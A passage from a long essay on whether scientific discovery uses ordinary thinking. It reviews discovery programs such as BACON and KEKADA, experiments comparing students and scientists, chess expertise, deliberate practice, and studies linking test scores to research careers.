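The main objection to BACON is that its creators did the hard part of discovery themselves when they prepared the program's representation of the data by hand. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argue that this makes BACON a flawed model of discovery. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, whereas BACON received a few columns of numbers that its creators knew to be connected by a law. The same objection applies to Qin and Simon's experiment, in which participants did not have to decide that distance and period were the quantities to compare.

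A program could try every pair of quantities only after someone had listed the quantities. If Kepler had listed 20 for each planet, a computer could run BACON's rules on all 190 pairs almost instantly. But an astronomer can't observe a planet's average distance from the Sun directly. It makes sense as a quantity only to someone who thinks that the planets go round the Sun, and calculating it from observations takes a good deal of geometry.

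Chalmers and colleagues also anticipate the reply that a separate "representation module" could prepare the data and pass it to a program like BACON. They argue that this can't work even in principle, because making sense of a situation can't be separated from the rest of thinking. This is harder to establish than the weaker claim that BACON leaves out an important part of discovery. But the weaker claim is enough to show that the program's success does not prove Simon's thesis.

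A scientist also has to decide whether to believe the data. Heeffer gives an example from the study of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water. In the second century, Ptolemy published a table of the angles. As the incoming ray tilts in steps of 10 degrees, the angle in the water goes from 8 to 15.5 to 22.5 to 29 degrees, and throughout the table each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Real measurements are rarely so regular, and somebody had probably adjusted Ptolemy's figures to fit a rule ancient astronomers often used to make tables.

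Heeffer found that a simple quadratic formula fits Ptolemy's table perfectly, so a program that looked for the best formula would have found the wrong law. Kepler worked from a nearly identical table by Witelo, a medieval scholar. Kepler never found the correct law of refraction, but he noticed the same regular steps and concluded that Witelo had altered his measurements. None of BACON's three rules would have flagged the data as suspect.

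In 1987, five years before Chalmers and colleagues published their objection, Simon argued that scientists also choose problems and representations by searching for them, using the same general methods they use to search for laws.

Simon uses surprise to explain where problems come from. As a student in 1935, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. Economics had taught him that officials should move money from one to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. He saw nobody doing this. Without his training in economics, he says, the officials' behaviour would have looked entirely natural. On reflection, he couldn't see how they could follow the rule, because nobody knew how to compare a tidier playground with a better-led game. He then began to ask how people make decisions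 when they cannot work out the best one, and he worked on that problem for the next fifty-two years.

Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built a program called KEKADA around this idea to simulate the research in which the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out how the body makes urea. KEKADA predicts the results of experiments, and when a result does not match, explaining the mismatch becomes its next problem. This partly answers the objection, because the program chooses some of its own problems. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes the urea work as the first detailed simulation of experimental discovery, and considers the earliest computer models too simple to capture the gist of the process.

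But someone still had to give KEKADA the knowledge of biochemistry it bases its expectations on. Simon also concedes that he and Kulkarni had not worked out what they would have to add to KEKADA before it could make the discovery he made in Milwaukee.

Simon showed that the way a problem is represented can greatly affect how hard it is. Suppose two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game as noughts and crosses played on a square of those numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Most people find it much easier with the square, although the moves are the same. In experiments with disguised versions of another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, Simon and his colleagues found that people took up to sixteen times as long on one version as on another.

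Simon had much less to say about how people find a good representation. His program UNDERSTAND could turn a puzzle's written instructions into a representation that a problem-solving program could use, but such instructions already list the pieces and legal moves. He again had no explanation for a picture that had helped him in his own research, this time of heat spreading through a building divided into rooms and cubicles. His answer to the objection was therefore mostly a plan for future research, and in 1987 nobody had shown that ordinary search could supply the representations that BACON lacked.

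However, the objection doesn't support the separate-mechanism answer. Chalmers and colleagues consider making sense of messy situations fundamental to all human thought. We do it whenever we follow a conversation in a noisy room or work out why a friend is upset. If Chalmers and colleagues are right, BACON fails as a model of discovery because it leaves out an ability that nearly everyone has.

### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

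BACON also does not choose which experiments to run. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, describe discovery as two searches, one through possible hypotheses and the other through possible experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to try, and a surprising result suggests a new hypothesis.

To watch people do both, Dunbar and Klahr used a toy robot tank called BigTrak. The user presses keys to enter a list of instructions, such as "forward 2" or "fire 4", and the tank then carries them out. They taught 20 university students every key except one, marked RPT, and asked them to find out how it worked. The students knew that it meant "repeat" and that it took a number.

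RPT 3 makes the tank repeat the last three instructions once. Most students guessed that the number set how many times to repeat something, as it does for the other keys. No student started with the right idea, but 19 of the 20 worked it out within the 45 minutes allowed, taking about 20 minutes on average.

Some experiments on the tank are much better than others at separating the students' hypotheses. The program "forward 1, RPT 1" moves the tank forward twice, which fits nearly all of them. A better program is "forward 2, right 15, fire 4, left 30, RPT 3". The tank runs the program, then repeats the last three steps: it turns right, fires and turns left once more. Among the common hypotheses, only the correct one predicts this. If the number after RPT counted repetitions, the tank would repeat either the last turn or the whole program three times.

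Thirteen of the students gave up on their first idea and tried different programs without any clear hypothesis until they saw a result like this. The other seven reached the answer mainly by thinking about what else the number could mean. Dunbar and Klahr asked ten more students to list possible rules before they touched the key. Five listed the correct one, which confirmed that thinking could be enough.

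Children did much worse. Of 22 children aged 8 to 11, only two found the rule, although 14 said they were certain they had. The children ran the most informative kind of experiment as often as the adults did, in 17% of their programs, so a lack of useful experiments doesn't explain their failure. But when a result contradicted the idea that the number counted repetitions, they modified the idea instead of dropping it. For example, some decided that the tank repeated the program one time fewer than the number, or half as many times. They accepted a hypothesis if it explained the latest result, and when reminded of earlier results that it didn't explain, they said the tank usually worked the way they thought.

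The adults' results support the view that ordinary thinking and research ability rest on the same mechanisms, because students with no special training in research could guess, test and revise. The children's results are harder to interpret. All the children had taken 45 hours of programming lessons, but the adults probably still knew more about the ways a command can work, and Dunbar and Klahr think this helped them find the right kind of hypothesis. The habit of checking a new idea against old results looks more like a skill than a piece of knowledge. Most people may pick it up as they grow up, or it may be unusually common among students at a selective university.

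The BigTrak task is also very limited. The common hypotheses differed in only four ways, such as whether the tank repeats one step or the whole program, and each test took seconds. Real research has many more possibilities and much slower tests, so a weakness that delays a student by ten minutes with BigTrak might delay a scientist by years.

### Scientists and students on the same problem

The experiments described so far tested students or children. A few psychologists gave students and researchers the same problem to find out what researchers have that students lack. They included scientists from outside the field to separate knowledge of a subject from skill in research. Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe two earlier studies of this kind and their own in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*.

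In 1983, James Voss and his colleagues asked people to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and having to raise crop production. Political scientists, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union, spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few general solutions. Chemists and undergraduates went almost straight to a long list of concrete proposals. Only the specialists on the Soviet Union supported their solutions with long chains of argument.

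The chemists' results count against the idea that scientific training makes people better at every kind of problem. But the chemists may have had the relevant skills and known too little about Soviet farming to use them.

In a 1993 study, Jan Maarten Schraagen gave participants a task closer to their own field. He asked psychologists and psychology students to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors who had never worked on taste planned as systematically as those who specialised in the senses, and both groups planned more systematically than graduate students and undergraduates. But the specialists' designs were much better. The other professors' plans were logical but often wouldn't have worked in practice.

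Schunn and Anderson thought both problems were closer to engineering than to science, and neither let people learn from results. So they built a simulated laboratory and asked people to explain the spacing effect, the finding that we remember things better if we leave longer gaps between study sessions. Participants received two theories. In one, a memory becomes tied to the surroundings and mood in which we study. Longer gaps tie it to more varied circumstances, which makes a match with the circumstances of the test more likely. In the other, the mind uses the gaps between past appearances of a piece of information to estimate how long it will need it, and forgets it more slowly if it expects to need it for longer. Participants could vary six things, such as the gap between sessions and the delay before the test, and the computer gave them realistic results.

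Four of the participants were professors who studied memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had published about as much, but hardly anything on memory. The other 30 were undergraduates from a range of subjects. Schunn and Anderson divided the undergraduates into a higher and a lower group by their scores on a mathematics entrance test.

Both groups of professors had several skills that many of the undergraduates lacked. The differences were clearest on three measures:

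| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates with higher scores | Undergraduates with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Average rate of breaking three rules for choosing values | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged at least one theory by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |

The rules for choosing values are simple. For example, comparing gaps of 5 and 15 minutes is better than comparing gaps of 2 minutes and 5 days, and it is little use comparing two values so close together that any difference in the results will be tiny.

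The professors were also much better at spotting interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In the simulation, long gaps between sessions helped more when the test came later. Many undergraduates missed this, and they often reported interactions that were only noise. Schunn and Anderson found that, after accounting for these false reports, the undergraduates could not tell real interactions from noise. But they were nearly as good as the professors at interpreting the effects of individual factors. The memory researchers drew the right conclusion for 94% of the factors they had varied, compared with 82% for the other psychologists and 78% and 73% for the two groups of undergraduates. These differences were not statistically significant.

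Knowledge of memory research also mattered. One of the theories made it important for gaps and delays to be similar in length. The memory researchers always chose similar lengths, while the other psychologists often didn't. All four memory researchers correctly rejected the theory about surroundings and mood, but far fewer people in the other groups did.

Schunn and Anderson's study is some of the best laboratory evidence for the added-skills answer. Many of the bright students in the study never used the experiments to test the theories, which was the purpose of the task, even though they worked on the problem for as long as the professors did. The professors from other areas of psychology tested the theories from their first experiment.

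The results also raise doubts about Simon's account of insight as recognition. He developed it partly from studies of chess players, who see similar positions repeatedly. Schunn and Anderson argue that research problems are new even to experts, so recognition can't help them as much. Simon could answer that a new problem often has familiar parts, as his factorials did. Both views may be right, since neither a familiar formula nor a well-designed experiment is enough for most discoveries.

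The evidence for added skills has weaknesses. The experiment included only ten professors, all of them psychologists, so it can't show that the skills carry over from, say, physics to biology. Participants also received the problem, the theories and the factors to vary. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge that they did not test how people come up with research questions or theories, the same gap Chalmers and colleagues found in BACON.

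Schunn and Anderson also conclude that general reasoning ability does not explain the professors' advantage, because undergraduates with higher scores did only slightly better overall than those with lower scores. I find this less convincing. The most basic skill was using the theories to design experiments, and nine of the 14 higher-scoring undergraduates mentioned a theory, compared with one of the 16 lower-scoring ones. Even the lower group scored above the national median, so the experiment compared good students with very good ones and could easily have underestimated how much ability matters.

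It is also unclear whether the professors learned these skills during their careers or had them from the start. People who naturally connect experiments to theories may be more likely to become scientists. A better test would be to teach the skills to some undergraduates, chosen at random, and see whether, on a problem new to them, they designed experiments as the professors did.

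## How experts come to differ from beginners

How people become experts is easier to study in chess than in science, because ratings measure each player's strength fairly precisely. Psychologists can also separate what players have learned from their general memory ability.

### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players choose a move. He found hardly any difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters started from better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters also had much better memory for positions from real games. After seeing one for five seconds, they could rebuild it almost perfectly, and weaker players could not.

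Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 pieces correctly from memory at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then arranged the same numbers of pieces at random. All three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions, and the master had no advantage. If the master simply had a better memory in general, he should have done better on the random boards too.

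Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master sees the board in chunks, which are familiar patterns stored and recognised as single units. Most people can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind for a few seconds. Thirty random letters are far too many, but anyone who reads English can repeat a thirty-letter sentence after one glance, because it contains only six or seven words. A master recognises a castled king behind its pawns in the same way that a reader recognises a word. If short-term memory holds five chunks of four or five pieces each, the master can rebuild a board of more than 20 pieces with the same short-term memory as a beginner.

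On this account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the arrangement of the pieces comes from long-term memory, which a player fills over years of practice. The timing fits this, because players placed pieces in bursts. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand side by side or have the same colour. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one only slightly more often than chance would predict. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of just three kinds, including pawn chains.

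The master recalled 7.7 chunks from an average middle-game position and the beginner 5.3, though the numbers should be about the same if masters differ only in the size of their chunks. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into something larger, or fill gaps from his general knowledge of chess. In later experiments, players mostly recalled no more than three chunks, and the masters' chunks could be very large, which fits the theory better. Gobet (1996) describes the original theory as a first approximation. Critics have challenged the theory's account of short-term memory and its estimate that professional players know about 50,000 chunks.

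The master's lack of any advantage on random boards also turned out to be slightly misleading. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had included such boards. In 12 of them the strongest group recalled more pieces than the weakest, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own, which had one player at each level. If skill made no difference, the chance of the strongest group winning at least 12 times out of 13 would be

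$$\frac{13+1}{2^{13}}\approx 0.0017$$

Stronger chess players have only a small advantage in recalling randomly arranged pieces. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is a heavy favourite to win, but on average recalls only about one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a position in a real game.

Gobet and Simon argue that this small advantage supports the chunk theory, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance and a player who knows more patterns finds more of them. Their computer program, which learned patterns only from real games, also recalled more of the random boards as it learned more.

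The chess experiments show how people with ordinary short-term memory can do something that looks superhuman, as we would expect if the continuity answer is right. They don't show that everybody could become a master. Masters recall random boards poorly, which rules out a much better general memory, but some people may still learn chess patterns faster than others.

### How physicists see a problem

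Physicists also recognise familiar patterns, but a beginner may not see what the patterns have in common. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as ramps or springs, while the doctoral students tended to group problems that they could solve with the same law of physics.

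Suppose one problem asks how fast a block is moving when it reaches the bottom of a smooth ramp, and another asks how hard someone must push to hold a block still on a ramp. A third asks how far a falling weight squashes a spring. The two ramp problems look alike, but the sliding block has more in common with the spring. In both cases something falls through a height $h$ and the energy it loses takes another form, which is motion for the block and compression for the spring:

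$$mgh=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \qquad\qquad mgh=\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $g$ the strength of gravity, $v$ the block's speed, $k$ the stiffness of the spring and $x$ the distance the spring is compressed. These equations don't help with the problem of holding a block still, which is solved by balancing forces. A student who groups the two problems together because both involve ramps may well start one of them the wrong way.

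Simon left open how people find good representations, but in textbook mechanics they learn them partly from other people. Physicists took a long time to develop the modern idea of energy, which students now learn in their first course. This fits the added-skills answer, since an intelligent adult is unlikely to discover conservation of energy just by observing ramps more closely. It is also compatible with continuity, because a law of physics is knowledge and people routinely sort things into categories.

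However, every problem in the experiment had a known solution, and the doctoral students already knew the relevant laws. Researchers often have to work on a problem before anyone knows what kind of problem it is. The two groups may have differed in ability as well as training, because people who struggle with mechanics rarely go on to a doctorate in physics.

### The dispute over practice

If experts differ from beginners mainly in what they have stored in memory, practice should explain much of the difference. As Gobet and Simon note, Simon and Chase estimated in 1973 that a high level of expertise takes about 10,000 hours, or ten years, of intense practice and study.

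The psychologist Anders Ericsson developed the best-known theory of expertise, which is based on deliberate practice. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, define this as activity designed to improve performance, usually with a teacher's guidance, feedback and repeated attempts to correct mistakes, so playing chess with friends does not count. They asked violin students at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, good students for about 5,300, and students training to be music teachers for about 3,400. Ericsson argued that deliberate practice explains most of the difference between experts and other people, and he doubted that innate ability matters much apart from physical traits such as height.

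Stronger chess players have spent more time on chess. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, a Chess.com article, describes a study of 104 players by the psychologist Fernand Gobet. Unrated players had spent an average of about 8,300 hours on the game, compared with about 27,900 for International Masters, who rank just below grandmasters. The extra hours may not explain all of the difference in skill, because people who are good at chess have more reason to keep playing.

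*Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined the results of the available studies. Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These percentages are squared correlations, so the figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. If practice and performance both follow bell curves, about two-thirds of the people who practise more than the average player will also play better than average. With a correlation of 0.1, or 1% of the variance, the proportion is 53%.

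Practice therefore matters a great deal in games, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Ericsson reasonably objected that many of the studies counted activities his definition excludes. People's memories of how much they practised years ago are also unreliable, which would hide some of the effect. The tiny figure for professions is especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that practice does little for professionals or that nobody has measured their practice and performance well.

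General ability explains some of the rest. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) found that chess players do better than non-players on tests related to intelligence. Among chess players, *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of about 0.24, or about 6% of the variance, between chess skill and fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The relationship was stronger among young and less skilled players than among adults and highly skilled ones. These larger reviews overturned what Gobet, who also worked on the 2017 review, and Simon wrote in 1996, when the few studies of chess players outside chess had found no advantage over other people and no link between chess skill and general cognitive ability.

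Ability might matter most while people are learning the basics, and less once they know thousands of patterns. Or the best players may all be quite intelligent, which would make the effect of intelligence hard to detect among them. Both explanations are compatible with an ordinary mechanism that works better in some people than in others. The differences in skill that neither practice nor test scores explain may include talent, but they also include the effects of motivation, good teaching, luck and measurement error.

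### The early years of the very best

The factors that make people good may differ from those that make a few of them outstanding. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Hambrick and Macnamara, reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, leading chess players and composers. They accept that, among young people and adults below the highest level, more practice and better early performance are associated with better results later.

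Among the very best performers, though, those who achieved the most tended to have progressed more slowly at first. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three peaked an average of 48 rating points higher than players who had ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had averaged 62 points lower. The early publications of future Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less impact than those of nominees who never won. German laureates took longer to become professors than winners of the country's highest science award who never won a Nobel Prize. Laureates were also more likely to have studied or worked in other fields, by a bit over half a standard deviation.

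Güllich and colleagues also report that the best young performers and the best adults are nearly 90% different people. In sport, 18% of international juniors later competed internationally as adults, and 28% of international adults had done so as juniors. The proportion of people in either group who belonged to both is then

$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{0.18}+\dfrac{1}{0.28}-1}\approx 0.12$$

This way of counting makes the overlap look small. If half of each group also belonged to the other, the calculated overlap would be only a third. Early success is still a strong predictor, since the odds of competing internationally as an adult are about 49 times as high for international juniors as for other young athletes.

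The reversal among top performers is more surprising, but it could come from how researchers choose their samples. *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports a similar argument with simulations and with data from chess and athletics.

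An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists are early stars and that 20 of them go on to do outstanding work. Of the other 900, 90 do, so early stars are twice as likely to do outstanding work. A prize committee receives nominations for everyone who has done outstanding work, for half of the remaining early stars, because they are famous, and for a tenth of everyone else. The nominees therefore include 60 early stars, of whom 20 (33%) have done outstanding work, and 171 others, of whom 90 (53%) have. Among the nominees, early success appears to be a disadvantage.

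Güllich and colleagues reply that a narrow range of performance could not produce a negative relationship. They are right about the simplest case. If early and adult performance are positively related and follow bell curves, choosing only the best adults weakens the correlation but leaves it positive. The correlation becomes negative only if early success also affects who gets into the sample, as it does in the example. This seems quite likely for Nobel nominees, since a reputation probably helps a scientist get nominated. It is harder to see how early success would affect world chess rankings, but that comparison involves only 24 players.

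So the evidence doesn't yet show that slow early progress helps anyone become outstanding. Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several fields might help people find the one that suits them, make them better learners, or protect them from burnout. If it makes them better learners, that would be good evidence for the added-skills answer, but Güllich and colleagues don't test these explanations against one another. They also note that many of the very best practised a lot and were ahead of most of their peers when they were young.

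### Watching molecular biologists

Prizes and publications reveal little about how scientists think. In *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar, who had also worked on the BigTrak experiments, describes a year he spent observing four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He read grant proposals and drafts, and interviewed scientists before and after they presented their work. He concentrated on recordings of the weekly laboratory meetings because the scientists reasoned aloud there and often came up with new ideas, whereas in interviews they frequently could not remember how they had arrived at an idea.

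Dunbar found that scientists made 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two came from outside biology. One of the two compared a chance result from a laboratory technique to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both only to explain something to colleagues, although people often associate scientific creativity with distant analogies, such as Ernest Rutherford's supposed comparison of the atom to the solar system. Of the rest, 40 came from the same organism and 57 from a different one. For example, someone who wants to know what a gene in the malaria parasite does might look at a similar gene in clams. Scientists found more than half of the comparisons with other organisms by searching computer databases for genes with similar sequences.

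Everybody compares things, but few people would think of comparing two genes, and fewer would know which differences matter. Dunbar's results therefore fit the idea that researchers apply ordinary reasoning to a large store of specialised knowledge, helped by tools that other people don't have.

The scientists also had a lot of practice with failed predictions. In four meetings at one laboratory, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 40 results for which the researchers had made a prediction, and 18 of them were unexpected. The groups had 176 exchanges about the unexpected results and only 23 about the expected ones. Ten results contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of these led to new hypotheses. The children in the BigTrak experiment had mostly kept their first idea and modified it. But scientists also ignored some unexpected results, especially early in a project when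 a result contradicted only an assumption they had made to get the experiment working.

Dunbar thinks scientists may learn to deal with surprises because they encounter so many. Colleagues also made it harder for scientists to keep a bad explanation. At one meeting, a researcher studying HIV drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and other members of the laboratory narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. In that laboratory, 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person.

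Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened. A researcher studying autoimmune disease expected one type of immune cell to enter only the heart and another only the joints, but he found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the cells had in common, and the group worked out that entering an organ and causing disease there must be separate mechanisms. A week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had come about. The researcher never recalled the analogies the group had used or mentioned that they had reasoned it out together. This is a good reason to be careful with scientists' own stories of sudden inspiration.

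Dunbar concludes that discoveries involve the same kinds of thinking as routine laboratory work, and that these scientists stood out because they took risks in choosing what to study. The recordings support his first conclusion quite well. His explanation of the scientists' success is much weaker, because he chose laboratories that were already famous and did not compare them with less successful ones, whose scientists may have taken just as many risks.

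### How far chess can stand for research

Chess players know what they are trying to achieve, find out within hours whether they have done it, and meet similar positions thousands of times. Researchers have to choose their own goals, may wait years for a result, and may never learn whether an abandoned project would have worked. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge in *Scientific Discovery* (1998) that even in the simulated laboratory used to test professors and students, participants did not have to think up the theories or the list of variables they could change.

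Performance is also much easier to measure in games than in research. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe Ericsson's approach as emphasising objective performance on standard tasks over reputation or qualifications. No standard task captures the whole of a researcher's job, so studies of scientists tend to rely on citations and prizes, which also depend on fashion and other people's judgement.

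The basic result about memory probably carries over to research. Gobet and Simon list studies that found experts remembered meaningful material better than beginners in bridge, electronics and computer programming, among other fields. The biologists Dunbar studied drew on a similar store of familiar cases. When they made an analogy within one organism, they usually recalled a specific experiment, often from their own laboratory.

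The figures for practice are a much poorer guide. Deliberate practice depends on repeating a task and getting feedback, but a scientist may choose only a few dozen major problems in a career. If some scientists choose better than others, they may have learned this from those few choices, from watching their supervisors, or in some way that has no counterpart in chess. We can't learn which from studies of chess players, because they don't have to choose what problem to work on.

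## Test scores and scientific careers

Long-term studies of careers measure research performance more directly than chess ratings do, though only through crude indicators such as doctorates, publications and patents. These studies can show whether tests of ordinary thinking predict research performance among people with similar training. The tests should predict it if research doesn't rest on a separate mechanism.

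### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the best-known study of test scores and scientific careers at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. As Lubinski and Benbow (2006) explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, school tests are too easy to distinguish a very able 12-year-old from an extraordinary one, because both answer almost everything correctly. Stanley therefore took children who had scored in the top 3% on a school test and gave them the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. Most had not studied algebra, so they had to reason through problems that older students had learned to solve in class.

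The study follows more than 5,000 people in five groups. Three of the groups had to reach successively higher SAT scores, and these are the percentages who had earned doctorates by the age of 33:

| SAT score required at about 12 or 13 | Roughly how rare | Any doctorate, including law and medicine | Doctorate in mathematics, engineering, computing or physical science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 in mathematics or 370 verbal | 1 in 100 | About 25% | 5.6% of men, 1.4% of women |
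| 500 in mathematics or 430 verbal | 1 in 200 | Over 30% | 13.1% of men, 2.1% of women |
| 700 in mathematics | 1 in 10,000 | Over 50% | 28.0% of men, 10.0% of women |

About 1% of Americans earn any doctorate. The last column is a better guide to research, since most lawyers and doctors don't do any. But it leaves out biology and the social sciences, which the women chose more often. The highest-scoring group included only 24 women, so the 10% figure for them represents two or three people.

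The groups differed in more than their scores, since most of the first came from Maryland in the early 1970s and the third came from all over the country about a decade later. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, avoided this problem by comparing people within the same group. The top quarter had averaged 620 in mathematics and the bottom quarter 455, and everyone was in the top 1% for their age. The top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, and more of them won tenure at leading universities.

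Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report a similar comparison of more than 2,300 participants by their combined mathematics and verbal scores. About 25 years after the test, 13.2% of the top quarter held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial Than Moderately High Intelligence*, a page from a company that sells intelligence tests, describes the top quarter as 3.01 times more likely to hold one. But that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

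$$\frac{0.132/0.868}{0.048/0.952}\approx 3.0$$

The top quarter was actually about 2.75 times as likely to hold a patent. The same correction applies to the company's figures of 3.56 for doctorates and nearly 5 for some publications, and it is larger for common outcomes. If 20% of the bottom quarter had earned doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter had, which is 2.4 times as many.

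High scorers might produce more only because their scores get them into graduate school. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tested this by comparing people whose highest degree was at the same level. Among 1,586 participants, those with higher mathematics scores at age 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This is evidence against a separate mechanism for research that is unrelated to everyday reasoning, although people with the same level of degree may still differ in upbringing, interests or amount of practice.

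Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, describe research on talented students who had more opportunities to study science and mathematics before university, such as advanced courses and competitions. These students went on to earn more doctorates and produce more publications and patents than talented students with fewer opportunities, even after the researchers partly accounted for mathematical ability. Students who seek out such opportunities may already be more interested in science, so motivation could explain part of the difference.

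Most of the highest scorers did not become researchers. Lubinski and Benbow's 2021 review reports that, of 320 participants who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning, 24% had published a peer-reviewed article, 15% held a patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. Among 259 people with equally rare scores whom Duke University followed, the figures were 39%, 9% and 4.3%. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that 4.1% of people in two of the less selective groups had earned tenure at a major research university four decades after the test.

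Many high scorers wanted to do something other than science. The study's fifth group consists of 714 people who had already chosen science and were in the first two years of graduate school at top American departments in 1992. About ten years later, 26.6% of them held patents, compared with 19.0% of the people who had scored at least 700 in mathematics as children. The two groups were about equally successful at getting university posts. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) looked for early differences between the graduate students who became scientific leaders over 25 years and those who did not. According to Wai and Brown's summary, the leaders worked longer hours and were more focused on their work.

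### Mathematical Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which teenagers try to solve six hard problems. The problems require proofs, so they are closer to research mathematics than the SAT is. In *Invisible Geniuses*, the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced contestants' later careers and found that those who had scored higher went on to publish more mathematics and receive more citations. Even the weaker contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so this is further evidence that differences in scores predict later achievement even among top students.

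An Olympiad score reflects training as well as ability, because national teams practise intensively. The result therefore fits both the continuity answer and the added-skills answer. Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from poorer countries later produced less mathematics than equally scoring contestants from richer countries, so the skill behind a high score was not enough without the chance to use it. The contest also doesn't test the choice of problem, because the organisers choose problems they already know how to solve.

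### Does ability stop mattering above an IQ of 120?

Among the precocious children, higher scorers still tended to produce more in their careers even within the top 1% of ability, which Lubinski and Benbow say starts at an IQ of about 137. This is strong evidence against the common belief that ability helps only up to a threshold, often put at an IQ of 120, or roughly the top 9% of the population. It also counts against a 2005 letter to *Science*, in which 79 university administrators and scientists wrote that there was little evidence that the very highest scorers had more successful scientific careers.

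The threshold may seem plausible because of a statistical effect. Researchers often split a sample at 120 and calculate a correlation for each part. People above 120 have a narrower range of scores, and a narrower range makes a correlation smaller even if each extra point of ability is worth exactly as much as before. If the correlation in the whole population is $r$, and the sample has only a fraction $u$ of the normal spread of scores, the correlation in the sample is

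$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose that test scores and research ability correlate at 0.5, and that scientists have half the normal spread of scores. Then

$$r'=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{\sqrt{1-0.25+0.0625}}\approx0.28$$

and test scores account for about 8% of the variance in research ability among scientists, compared with 25% in the population. Anyone who studies only eminent scientists should therefore expect to find a weak correlation between test scores and eminence, whether or not there is a threshold.

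Restricting the range of ability weakens correlations even more within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow emphasise that the top 1% covers more than a third of the whole range of ability, since IQs run from about 137 to over 200. But very few people score near the upper end, and if IQs follow a bell curve, half of the top 1% score below about 141. The spread within this group is then less than a third of the spread in the general population, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.18. This is why researchers needed large samples and a difficult test to find differences at this level.

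Most research on the threshold uses creativity tests instead of career outcomes. People usually get a couple of minutes to think of as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as an umbrella. In *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) analysed two samples, of 456 and 438 people, in three ways and found no point at which the relationship between intelligence and creativity changed. The correlation was 0.19 in the first sample and 0.27 in the second.

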